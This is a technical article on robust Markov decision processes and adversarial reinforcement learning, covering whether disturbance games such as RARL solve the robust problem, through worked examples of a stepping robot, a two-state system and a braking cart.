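# When zero-sum disturbance games solve the robust Markov decision process

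## The robust decision problem and the game used to solve it

A robust Markov decision process is a model of decision-making over time in which the decision maker does not know exactly how the system responds to actions, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A common way to look for a robust policy is to train the agent against an adversary, a second learner that disturbs the simulator to lower the agent's reward. The two then play a zero-sum game, in which one learner's gain is the other's loss. The agent ends up with the robust policy if the equilibrium of this game solves the original problem and training reaches that equilibrium, but either condition can fail.

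### The decision problem

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel P, the rule that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of each next state s′ after state s and action a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, scores a policy by its expected discounted return,

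R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the expectation E runs over the trajectories that π and P generate together, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take a simulated walking robot. Its states are joint angles and velocities, its actions are motor torques, and its reward is forward speed. The designer's simulator assumes a mass of 10 kg and a certain floor friction, and these two numbers fix one kernel, the nominal model. The real robot may weigh anything from 8 to 12 kg and may walk on carpet or on ice. Every combination of mass and friction gives another kernel, and the collection of them is the uncertainty set 𝒫. The robust problem is

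max over policies π of min over kernels P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and a robust optimum is a policy that maximizes it. Such a policy may not have the highest average return. For example, a gait that earns 120 on carpet and 10 on ice has a higher average over the two floors than one that earns 60 on carpet and 55 on ice, but its worst case is 10 rather than 55.

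### Two steps, two masses

With a change of labels, a small example of Grand-Clément's becomes a crude version of the robot. At the start of each stride the robot takes either a short step or a long one. Its mass is heavy or light, and the designer does not know which. A heavy robot stays upright only after a short step, a light robot only after a long one. Staying upright pays 1 and stumbling pays 0, and in both cases the next stride begins one period later. A robot that never stumbles therefore earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). In units of that sum, the returns are:

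| | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Always short steps | 1 | 0 |
| Always long steps | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of a short step under a stationary policy. The return is x if the robot is heavy and 1 − x if it is light. If the agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses the mass, its best choice is x = ½, which guarantees a return of ½. If the adversary chooses the mass first, the agent picks the matching step and gets a return of 1. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, here ½.

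A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has none, because the agent wants the step that matches the mass, and the adversary then wants the other mass. If the uncertainty set also includes intermediate masses, for which a short step succeeds with some probability p between 0 and 1 and a long step with probability 1 − p, the return becomes xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). At x = p = ½ the return is ½, and neither player can change it alone, so this pair is a saddle point. The gap has closed because an adversary who moves first can now limit the agent's return to ½.

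Grand-Clément proves the general connection for stationary policies and any compact (closed and bounded) uncertainty set: a saddle point exists exactly when the duality gap is zero. One half of the proof is a single chain. If (π₀, P₀) is a saddle point, then

max_π min_P R(π, P) ≥ min_P R(π₀, P) = R(π₀, P₀) = max_π R(π, P₀) ≥ min_P max_π R(π, P).

Moving first never helps a player, so the left end cannot exceed the right end and every term is equal. Hence π₀ attains the maximum on the left, which makes it a robust optimum among stationary policies. A policy with memory can do better. If only the two masses are possible, a robot with memory can take its first step at random, see whether it stumbles, and know its mass from then on. At γ = 0.9 that policy guarantees about 4.29, against 2.37 for the best stationary policy.

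### The disturbance game

In practice the adversary usually has its own policy ν rather than choosing a kernel directly. At every step both players see the state s, the agent picks an action a, the adversary picks a disturbance b (such as a push on a robot's foot), and the simulator draws the next state from a distribution that depends on s, a and b. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) gives this two-player formulation and notes that an equilibrium exists whenever the state and action sets are finite.

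Hold the adversary's policy fixed, and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process again, with the kernel

P_ν(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ν(s, b) P(s, a, b, s′).

The disturbance game thus has its own uncertainty set, which consists of every kernel that some adversary policy can produce. The construction does not guarantee that this set matches the set of kernels produced by the masses and frictions the designer had in mind.

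### From robust control to RARL

Engineers treated a wrong model as an opponent before deep learning. In H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, they represent the error in a model as a disturbance fed into the system, and design the controller to limit the effect of disturbances on the output. Morimoto and Doya brought this approach into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, first a conference paper and then a 2005 journal article. They recall the theorem that justifies treating modelling errors as disturbances, provided the errors are small enough. If the controller keeps the gain from disturbance to output error at or below a number g, the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose own gain, from output error back to disturbance, is below 1/g.

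Their game has an actor, which controls the system, and a disturber, which applies an input w. They add g²w² to the ordinary reward, which penalizes the disturber for large inputs. The the smaller g is, the weaker the penalty, and they warn that no suitable policy exists if g is too small. They tested the method on a pendulum. Near the upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear, the learned value function converged to the analytic solution, and the two learned policies came close to the analytic ones. For the harder task of swinging the pendulum up, they trained on a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then raised these to 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one did not, although the standard one had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. Because they changed one device to one new setting, the test shows that the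 controller can tolerate a large error but does not identify the worst case.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, carried the game over to neural networks and simulated robots with many joints. Their method, RARL, calls the agent the protagonist and trains the two players in turn:

1. Draw the weights of both policy networks at random.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both players acting, update the protagonist from its own actions and rewards, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
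3. Freeze the protagonist. Update the adversary in the same way, on the same reward with the sign reversed.
4. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, and keep the last pair of policies.

The experiments updated policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. The experiments covered five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 50 random seeds for each. The scores below are for the best policy each method found, tested without an adversary.

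| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL scored about 7% higher than the baseline on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, matched it on the pendulum, and scored roughly 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over the 50 seeds, it led on all four of the harder tasks, which better supports the paper's claim that adversarial training helps even when nobody disturbs the robot. The paper also reports that RARL's policies kept far more of their reward than the baseline's when the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso, and the friction of the floor, were changed after training.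 RARL also did better when each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it.

These results looked like strong evidence for the paper's hypothesis that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changes between training and test conditions. The reasoning was physical. High friction, for instance, acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. The paper is less precise about which problem the method solves. Pinto and colleagues first write down the mean return over kernels, then reject this in favour of the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, and finally replace α with a limit on the adversary's force. They argue from intuition that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller α, but give no theorem that converts a force limit into a fraction of cases or a range of masses.

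Later tests were less favorable to RARL. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) froze driving policies and trained a new adversary to disturb their acceleration and steering. RARL's policies earned about the same reward as the baseline. Several causes could produce such a disappointing score, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

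### Three questions

Three things need checking before a policy trained this way can be called the robust optimum: whether the game describes the same problem as the uncertainty set (equivalence), whether training reaches the game's equilibrium (convergence), and whether the worst case reported for the finished policy equals the true one (measurement).

Whether the game is equivalent to the robust problem depends on the rules of the game as much as on the set of kernels. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single uncertainty set in which the agent can expect a reward of 55 if the adversary sees its latest action and 75 if it does not. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states conditions for an exact match. The main one is rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the dynamics at each state independently.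 The rules also matter for RARL's physical argument. By Newton's law, a body of mass m + d under a force F accelerates like a body of mass m under the force F − d × acceleration. Extra mass therefore acts as an extra force that depends on what the motors are doing at that instant. RARL's adversary sees only the state, so it cannot reproduce this force exactly against a protagonist that randomises. It can also apply forces that no change of mass would cause.

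Exact methods for solving such games take time exponential in the number of actions, so Pinto and colleagues used alternating updates instead, hoping they would approach the equilibrium. In the game of steps and masses, alternating exact best replies never converges: the best reply to short steps is the light robot, the best reply to the light robot is long steps, and the replies keep cycling through the table. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem in RARL, where the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and makes training unstable. Practitioners often limit the adversary by hand. *UACER* (2025), a method with the same kind of force-applying adversary, sets a maximum force for each task to keep the policy from collapsing.

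After training, the policy is frozen and an adversary searches for its worst case. Grand-Clément shows that this inner problem can be NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A poor search can only overestimate the policy's worst-case return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) therefore trained adversaries from ten random seeds against each frozen policy. It found that RARL was relatively robust to simple action noise, while its own method performed strongly against the learned adversaries, so the ranking of methods can depend on the type of disturbance used to test them.

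In the stepping robot example, a good answer to one question does not carry over to the others. If the adversary chooses p anywhere between 0 and 1 before the robot sets off, the game is the robust problem itself, but alternating best replies can stop at "always short steps", whose worst-case return is 0 when ½ was available. If the adversary instead sees each step before it sets the mass, every policy earns 0, so every policy belongs to an equilibrium and training is certain to find one. "Always short steps" therefore solves this second game, though it is still a poor answer to the original problem.

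Measurement can go wrong after everything else has gone right. Add to the uncertainty set a slippery floor on which either step succeeds with probability 0.4. Choosing each step half the time is still a robust optimum, now with a worst-case return of 0.4, and a tester who varies only the mass will report 0.5. An exact measurement, for its part, is no proof of optimality. Without the slippery floor, a robot that takes short steps with probability 0.7 has a return of 0.3 + 0.4p, so its worst case is exactly 0.3. That number says nothing about whether another policy could do better. For that, the tester needs a bound from the other side, which any single kernel P in the set supplies:

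min_P′ R(π, P′) ≤ robust optimum among stationary policies ≤ max_π′ R(π′, P).

At p = ½ every stationary policy earns ½, so the robot with 0.7 is at most 0.2 short of the optimum. The shortfall here is exactly 0.2, because choosing each step half the time attains the bound of ½.

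## Dynamics that are unknown but fixed, and adversaries that change them at every step

The designer of a walking robot may not know its mass, but the mass is the same in every pose and at every step. A disturbance adversary, by contrast, picks a new push at each step. If the game gives it control of the mass, it can make the robot heavy whenever the left foot lands and light whenever the right foot does.

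These two assumptions produce uncertainty sets of very different sizes. In a model with ten states and two possible masses, a fixed mass gives two kernels. An adversary that picks the mass separately in each state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kernels to choose from, and 1,022 of them describe a robot whose weight depends on its pose. The larger collection is the rectangular hull of the smaller one. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the kernel at each state can vary independently of the other states, and sa-rectangular if it can also vary independently for each action. The s-rectangular hull of a set 𝒫 is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it:

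Rec_s(𝒫) = the product over all states s of { P(s) : P in 𝒫 },

where P(s) collects the next-state probabilities at s for every action. The sa-rectangular hull, Rec_sa(𝒫), takes the product over state-action pairs instead.

### What the adversary has seen when it chooses

In his lecture notes, Grand-Clément lets the adversary choose a new kernel from the same compact set 𝒫 at every step. The adversary always knows the past states and actions, and Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases by what else it has seen.

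| The adversary chooses | Worst case for a stationary policy | Best policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| after the current state and action | a fixed kernel in Rec_sa(𝒫) | stationary, and a robust optimum over Rec_sa(𝒫) |
| after the current state, before the action | a fixed kernel in Rec_s(𝒫) | stationary, and the best stationary policy over Rec_s(𝒫) |
| before the current state | may need kernels that change over time | may need memory, unless 𝒫 is s-rectangular |

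RARL's adversary, which sees the state but not the protagonist's action, belongs in the middle row.

The hull appears for a simple reason. When the adversary arrives at a state, it needs only the probabilities for that state, and it may take them from any kernel in 𝒫. At the next state it may take them from another. The links that 𝒫 imposes between states therefore never bind, and 𝒫 and its hull produce the same game. If the agent's policy is stationary and held fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary discounted Markov decision process in which its actions are the available next-state probabilities. Such a process always has an optimal solution that picks one action per state and sticks to it. For the adversary, that solution is a single fixed kernel in the hull, so

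inf over changing adversaries of R(π, ·) = min over P in Rec_s(𝒫) of R(π, P).

A mass that depends only on the robot's pose can therefore do as much damage to a stationary policy as one that changes arbitrarily, so the adversary's extra power does not come from making the dynamics depend on time.

In the middle row, the agent's side of the result depends on convexity, as the stepping robot shows. The robot's mass matters in only one state, the start of a stride, so the set {heavy, light} is already s-rectangular and equals its own hull. Memory raised the robot's guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29 only because the mass stayed fixed. If the adversary can change the mass before every stride, the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. When the mass is fixed, solving the game therefore gives the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory does better.

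Adding the intermediate masses makes the set convex and removes the difference between the two problems. Memory doesn't help against a mass for which either step succeeds half the time, so both problems have the value 2.37. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that if the s-rectangular hull is convex, the game's optimal stationary policy is also optimal among all policies against fixed kernels in the hull. The hull is convex whenever 𝒫 is. If the adversary sees the action, the result holds without convexity.

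The problem in the last row of the table is harder to solve. An adversary that must choose before it sees the state works from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. The agent may also gain by changing its behaviour over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with four states and γ = ½, a policy that changes its action probabilities after the first step guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best stationary policy.

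### How loose the bound can be

Another of his examples quantifies the difference between a fixed kernel and a changing one. A system has two states, A and B, and only one action, and it starts in A. The reward at each step is 1 if the system stays where it is and 0 if it moves. The next state is A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, whatever the current state. The uncertainty set contains every q from 0 to 1. It is convex but not s-rectangular, because both states share the same q.

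Suppose first that q is unknown but fixed. The first step pays q on average. From then on the system is in A with probability q and in B with probability 1 − q, so it stays put with probability q² + (1 − q)². At γ = 0.9 the later steps carry a total weight of 9, and the return is

q + 9[q² + (1 − q)²] = 18q² − 17q + 9.

The minimum lies at q = 17/36, where the return is 359/72, or about 4.99. The most the system could ever pay is 10.

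If the adversary can change q at each step, it can alternate between q = 0 and q = 1, starting with q = 0. The system then moves at every step and never yields a reward. The adversary does not need to see the state, because its own choices determine where the system goes. The hull contains a fixed kernel that has the same effect, with q = 0 in state A and q = 1 in state B.

The original set is part of its hull, so a policy's worst case over the hull is no higher than its worst case over the original set. The game's value is therefore a lower bound on the robust optimum. In this example, the bound is 0 and the robust optimum is 4.99.

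The loose bound can also lead the game to select the wrong policy. Suppose that before the first step, the agent can decline to run the system and take a certain reward of 3 instead. Against a fixed q, running the system guarantees 4.99, so the robust optimum is to run it. In the game, running it guarantees 0, so the agent takes the 3. More training does not correct this, because taking the 3 is the game's exact equilibrium policy.

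Sometimes the hull gives the same return as the original set. Suppose the two states and the shared q are the same as before, but the reward depends only on the current state, 1 in A and 0 in B. The adversary now wants the system in B at all times, so it sets q = 0 once and has no reason to change it. The return is therefore 1 over both the original set and the hull.

Grand-Clément proves a general version for r-rectangular sets, where the next-state probabilities at every state and action are a known mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors, and each factor varies independently within its own set. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case over such a set as over its sa-rectangular hull. This is because the adversary does the most harm by making each factor put its weight on the states with the lowest future value, and this choice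 is worst at every state and action simultaneously. A robot's mass does not usually fit this pattern, because it is a single number that changes all the factors together.

### What the exact problem costs

When the game doesn't solve the problem with fixed kernels, solving that problem directly can be hard. Even the inner problem, finding the worst case of a given policy, remains NP-hard when the set of kernels is a convex polytope. Grand-Clément proved this with help from ChatGPT.

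The proof turns a graph into a decision process. The states are the graph's vertices, plus a starting state whose only step gives no reward. There is one action, and the next vertex is drawn from the same unknown distribution p at every step. A move between two linked vertices has reward 0, and any other move, including staying put, has reward 1. The adversary minimizes the return by spreading p evenly over the largest group of vertices that are all linked to one another. If that group has ω members and γ = ½, the worst-case return is exactly 1/ω. An efficient method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also find the size of the largest such group, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

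This hardness comes from sets with many dimensions. With one unknown mass, a designer can find the worst case by trying a fine grid of values, or sometimes directly, as with q in the quadratic above. Even with only two possible kernels, though, finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, including those with memory, is NP-hard in general, while evaluating a stationary policy takes just two routine calculations. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which studies sets defined by Lp norms, notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets.

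The optimal policy may also need memory, even when the set is convex. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the next state again follows one fixed, unknown probability p. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy has a worst-case return of −3.33. A policy with memory improves this to −2.66. It follows the same rule for two steps, then acts as if the state reached after the first step is the more common one. That single observation is weak evidence about p, but the agent can use it at every later step because p never changes.

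Training against an adversary that changes the dynamics at every step removes the benefit of this kind of learning. A walking policy could estimate the robot's mass from its first few steps and adjust its gait, but in the game the adversary can change the mass as soon as the policy has estimated it.

### When the score is an average

All of these results use discounted returns. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) prove in *Beyond discounted returns* that, under discounting, if the uncertainty set is convex, compact and s-rectangular, an adversary that responds to the full history cannot push the agent's return any lower than one that picks a single kernel and keeps it.

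The results differ when the objective is the long-run average reward per step. For sa-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a stationary, deterministic policy is still optimal against fixed kernels. For s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may not exist, and if one does, it may require memory.

The adversary's memory now matters too, as a game called the Big Match shows. At each step the agent chooses to stop or continue while the adversary chooses left or right. If the agent continues, its reward for that step is 1 against right and 0 against left, and the game goes on. If the agent stops, its reward is fixed from then on, at 1 per step if the adversary chose left at that step and at 0 if it chose right.

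Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first step, stops on heads, and continues forever on tails. If the opponent plays left with a fixed probability y, the agent earns y per step on heads and 1 − y on tails, so the average is ½ for any y. But an opponent that can change its behaviour can play right at the first step and left ever after. The agent then earns nothing on heads and a single reward of 1 on tails, so the long-run average is 0.

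If the agent knows the discount factor γ, it can secure half of the maximum return against either opponent by stopping at each step with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 at γ = 0.9. This probability shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, so no single policy of this form works for every γ close to 1. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, recall that against an unrestricted opponent, no policy that depends only on the state and the time, and no policy with finite memory, stays near-optimal for every discount factor close to 1. The single coin toss is enough if the opponent's probabilities are fixed.

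Grand-Clément and Vieille also construct a game in which the agent has to keep track of its opponent's past actions even though the opponent's probabilities never change. For a task scored by its long-run average, a designer therefore cannot assume that a fixed kernel and a changing one require the same policy, even when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and convex.

### Slowing the adversary down

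There are compromises between a mass that never changes and one that can jump at every step. The most direct option is to let the adversary draw one kernel at the start of an episode and keep it, which changes the training method as well as the game. Another is to limit how fast the adversary can change the dynamics.

In a time-constrained robust Markov decision process, the adversary controls a parameter such as the robot's mass but can change it by at most L per step. If the mass can range from 8 to 12 kg, L = 0 gives a fixed unknown mass and L = 4 kg gives the unrestricted adversary. At L = 0.04 kg, the mass needs 100 steps to cross its range, so the adversary can't make the robot heavy on one foot and light on the other within a stride. A larger L gives the adversary more options, so a policy's worst-case return never rises as L grows. The optimum for a small L is therefore a lower bound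 on the fixed-mass optimum, and this bound is at least as tight as the one from the unrestricted game. However, the agent usually can't see the current mass, so it has only partial information and the game is harder to solve.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply a similar limit to disturbances. They object that a standard adversary can blow the wind hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, and that preparing for this may make a policy too cautious. Their adversary adds a perturbation p_t to the agent's observation or its action, under two constraints:

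‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_t − p_{t+1}‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first constraint limits the size of each perturbation to ε, and the second limits its change from one step to the next to ε̄. Two perturbations of size at most ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the second constraint has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. Most of the experiments set ε̄ = ε/5.

Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agent and adversary policies and repeatedly trains new ones against a mixture of the opponents found so far. They prove that it reaches an approximate equilibrium when the horizon is finite and the actions are discrete. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, which use five MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). For each method, they trained ten seeds, attacked the finished agents with adversaries trained from scratch, and reported the seed with the median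 robust performance.

| What the adversary perturbs | GRAD's lead under standard attacks | GRAD's lead under coupled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| observations | no figure in the text | 45% on average over the strongest baseline |
| actions | 17% on Humanoid | 40% on Humanoid |
| both at once | over 20% on Humanoid | at least 10% on every task, 30% on several |

GRAD's large margins may come partly from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three easier tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the baselines that alternate between agent and adversary trained for 2 to 10 million. One of the baselines for attacks on observations did train against a coupled adversary, which makes that comparison fairer.

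Every coupled perturbation is also a legal standard perturbation, so in theory the standard adversary can do at least as much harm. Yet against WocaR-PPO, a strong earlier defence, the coupled attack worked well at ε̄ = 0.02 and grew weaker as Liang and colleagues relaxed the constraint. They suggest that the constraint helps the adversary by narrowing its search. If so, the less constrained adversaries failed to find stronger attacks that were available to them, and the returns measured against them were higher than the true worst-case return.

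The experiments provide less evidence about a wrong mass. Liang and colleagues run a test that they call model uncertainty and compare to a change in a robot's weight, but it replaces the agent's action with random noise with a probability of up to 0.2 and leaves the robot's mass unchanged. Limiting how fast a force can change also does not represent a fixed mass well, because the force that extra mass adds can jump when a foot hits the floor, and a slow-changing force cannot reproduce that jump.

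Another way to limit the adversary is to give it a budget. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément also covers, the adversary can depart from the nominal model at most K times along a trajectory. The agent sees each departure and knows how many remain. Adding this count to the state turns the problem into a turn-based game that standard dynamic programming solves, but with K + 1 times as many states.

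The two-state system from earlier illustrates the effect of a budget of K departures from the nominal model. The nominal model is q = ½, which gives a return of 5, and the adversary sees the state before it acts. Each departure reduces an expected reward of ½ to 0. Early rewards are discounted least, so the adversary uses its whole budget in the first K steps, which leaves a return of 5γᴷ. At γ = 0.9 that is 4.5 for one departure, 2.95 for five and 1.74 for ten. The worst case against a fixed q was 4.99. A single departure therefore does more harm than the worst fixed error, even though a fixed error departs from the nominal model at every step and would exceed any finite budget. Budgets suit rare shocks, such as a gust or a slip, better than constant errors, such as a wrong mass.

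A broader class, the k-rectangular sets, can describe a fixed mass. It applies to finite-horizon problems in which the agent visits each state at most once. The number k limits how many different sets of possible future dynamics can remain after the agent observes the past ones. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because past dynamics give no information about future ones, and a budget of K departures has k = K + 1. If the mass is fixed at one of two values that produce different dynamics in every state, k = 3, because either both values remain possible, or only the heavy one, or only the light one. The exact solution needs at most k copies of each state.

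However, the agent in this model sees the transition probabilities that the adversary chose, as well as the next state. If the robot had one of two possible masses, the agent would know which one for certain after one step. The stepping robot does learn its mass from a single stumble, but a real robot with noisy sensors would need many steps to tell 11 kg from 12 kg.

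## Choosing what the adversary may perturb

Besides limiting how often or how fast an adversary may act, the designer must choose what it acts on. The adversary could push on the robot's body, alter the robot's motor commands, change its mass and friction, or move it directly to another state. Each option gives the game a different set of transition kernels, which may or may not match the designer's uncertainty set.

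### Coverage and tightness

Write 𝒫 for the designer's uncertainty set and 𝒢 for the set of kernels P_ν that the adversary's policies can produce. Two inclusions matter:

- Coverage, 𝒫 ⊆ 𝒢: the adversary can reach every plausible kernel.
- Tightness, 𝒢 ⊆ 𝒫: every kernel the adversary can reach is plausible.

Under coverage, every policy π satisfies

min over P in 𝒢 of R(π, P) ≤ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

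so the policy's worst return in the game is a guarantee for the real problem. Under tightness the inequality runs the other way, and the guarantee is not needlessly low. With both, the game and the robust problem agree. Without coverage there is no guarantee at all, because a policy can earn 100 against every disturbance in the game and nothing under a plausible kernel outside it.

If 𝒫 links the transition probabilities at different states, as it does when an uncertain mass stays fixed, a game whose adversary acts at every step can at best be tight relative to the rectangular hull of 𝒫.

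### A braking cart

A cart shows how easily a force adversary can miss one inclusion or the other. Its state is its position x and its speed v, and its motor applies a force u of at most 1 N in either direction:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = u/m.

The cart's nominal mass m is 1 kg. It rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s, and full braking stops it in 0.5 m. If its true mass is 2 kg, the same braking force stops it in 1 m.

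The extra-force argument of Pinto and colleagues works here as long as the policy is deterministic. The heavy cart accelerates at u/2, which is what the nominal cart does under an added force w = −u/2. At full braking this is a push of 0.5 N towards the wall. The result depends on the adversary's force limit:

| Force limit | Longest stopping distance | Heaviest cart imitated at full braking |
|---|---|---|
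| 0.3 N | 0.71 m | 1.43 kg |
| 0.5 N | 1 m | 2 kg |
| 0.9 N | 5 m | 10 kg |
| 1 N | never stops | no finite mass |

A policy that starts braking 0.8 m from the wall keeps the cart from hitting it, whatever an adversary limited to 0.3 N does, but a 2 kg cart under the same policy hits the wall. Raising the limit to 0.5 N covers the 2 kg cart, but the limit is then too loose because it allows effects that extra mass can't produce. When the motor brakes at 0.2 N, for example, the adversary can push with 0.5 N and speed the cart up.

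The problem is worse for a lighter cart, because imitating a 0.5 kg cart takes a force as large as the motor's own, and an adversary with that much force can cancel the brakes. No fixed force limit therefore gives a useful game for masses between 0.5 and 2 kg. A limit that scales with the motor command u works better. If the disturbance w must lie between −u/2 and +u, the adversary can produce only the accelerations of carts between 0.5 and 2 kg, although it can still change the imitated mass from step to step.

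The same sign problem arises with friction. Suppose the designer knows the mass but not the friction, which is a force −kv with k between 0 and 0.5. Friction only helps the brakes, so the worst plausible stopping distance is still 0.5 m. A force adversary must be allowed 0.5 N to imitate the strongest friction at 1 m/s, but it will use that force to push the cart forwards. This is negative friction, which adds energy to the cart. The game therefore requires 1 m of braking distance, twice the most that any plausible cart needs.

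An adversary needs memory to imitate a delayed actuator. If the motor carries out each command one step late, the equivalent disturbance is w = (previous command) − (current command), and the cart's state does not include the previous command. This disturbance can reach 2 N when the command swings from one extreme to the other. A memoryless adversary with a 2 N limit could do at least as much harm as the delay against a stationary policy, so the guarantee would formally hold, but such an adversary also overpowers the motor. A better design adds the previous command to the state and lets the adversary choose which of the two commands the motor executes.

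An adversary that applies a force cannot reproduce some model errors, however large its limit. If the cart stands on a slow conveyor belt and v is its speed relative to the belt, the position equation becomes dx/dt = v + 0.2, and no force enters that equation. Under a policy that brakes fully whenever v is above zero, a cart starting 1.2 m from the wall stops within 1 m against any adversary with a 0.5 N limit. On the belt, the same policy brings v to zero after one second and 0.7 m, and the cart then drifts the remaining 0.5 m into the wall.

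### Matched and unmatched errors

Control theorists describe this difference by calling errors matched or unmatched. The system can be written as its nominal dynamics plus Bu + f(x), where the matrix B gives the effect of the motors and f(x) is the unknown error. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) defines f as matched if f(x) lies in the range of B at every state, and as unmatched otherwise. For the nominal cart, B is the column (0, 1), so the friction error (0, −kv) is matched and the belt's error (0.2, 0) is unmatched.

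A matched error can be written as f(x) = Bh(x), so it acts like an unwanted motor command h(x). Given h, a controller could subtract h(x) from its command and cancel the error if the motors were strong enough. An adversary that perturbs motor commands can produce the same error by adding h(x) to them. It therefore prepares the agent only for errors that the motors could undo. Errors that they could not undo are common in underactuated machines such as cars and quadrotors, which have fewer independent controls than directions of motion. In the 2022 paper, the controller cancels its estimate of the matched part, and a robust planner limits the effect of the rest.

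A force adversary has its own matrix D, which depends on where it pushes. RARL's pushes on a robot's torso and feet can act in directions that no single motor controls, so the range of D may include errors that are unmatched with respect to B. The designer can check coverage before training by finding, for each plausible error f and each of a sample of states, the w that brings Dw closest to f. The adversary cannot imitate the remainder, f − Dw, and its limit must be at least the size of w for it to imitate the rest. For the belt, the best w is zero, so the whole error remains.

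This test is stricter than the small-gain theorem, the stability result behind Morimoto and Doya's method, because the theorem does not require the adversary to reproduce each error.

### Four kinds of adversary

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, set several adversaries side by side in one model. They write the nominal system as dx/dt = a(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u, where x is now the whole state and θ collects physical parameters such as masses. An action adversary replaces u by u + ξ. A model adversary replaces θ by θ + ξ. A state adversary adds ξ to the right-hand side, and so perturbs the next state directly. With RARL's force adversary, that makes four ways of disturbing the dynamics:

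| Adversary | Errors it can imitate on the cart | Implausible effects |
|---|---|---|
| action | weak motor, friction, and extra mass up to its limit | drives the cart with the motor switched off |
| force | the same, and on a legged robot also pushes away from the motors | adds energy, as negative friction does |
| physical parameter | wrong values of the listed parameters, exactly | changes the mass between steps |
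| next state | any error up to its limit, including the belt | moves the cart while its speed is zero |

The next-state adversary makes coverage easiest to achieve and tightness hardest. A single limit on the length of ξ also mixes units, so a limit large enough to allow the 0.5 m/s² acceleration error caused by doubling the mass also allows a belt running at 0.5 m/s. Lutter and colleagues acknowledge that one adversary with a large enough range could replace all the others, but they expect the resulting policy to be too conservative because such an adversary does not reflect the structure of the simulator's errors.

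In this setting, the worst disturbance has a closed form. Let V be the value function, which gives the future return from each state. If the length of the disturbance ξ is limited, the state adversary always uses the maximum length and points ξ against the gradient of V. The action adversary does the same after projecting the gradient onto the directions the motors control. If each parameter has its own range, the worst value of each is at one end of its range, and which end may depend on the state.

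Letting the adversary vary the cart's mass from 1 to 2 kg solves the fixed-mass problem exactly. The motor changes the value at the rate (u/m) × ∂V/∂v, minus the penalty for effort. An optimal policy pushes in the direction that raises V, so the first term is never negative, and it is smallest at the largest mass. 2 kg is therefore the worst mass in every state where V is smooth, and the adversary gains nothing by changing it. A walking robot's mass also acts through gravity, which can help in one part of the stride and hurt in another, so the adversary may have a reason to switch masses.

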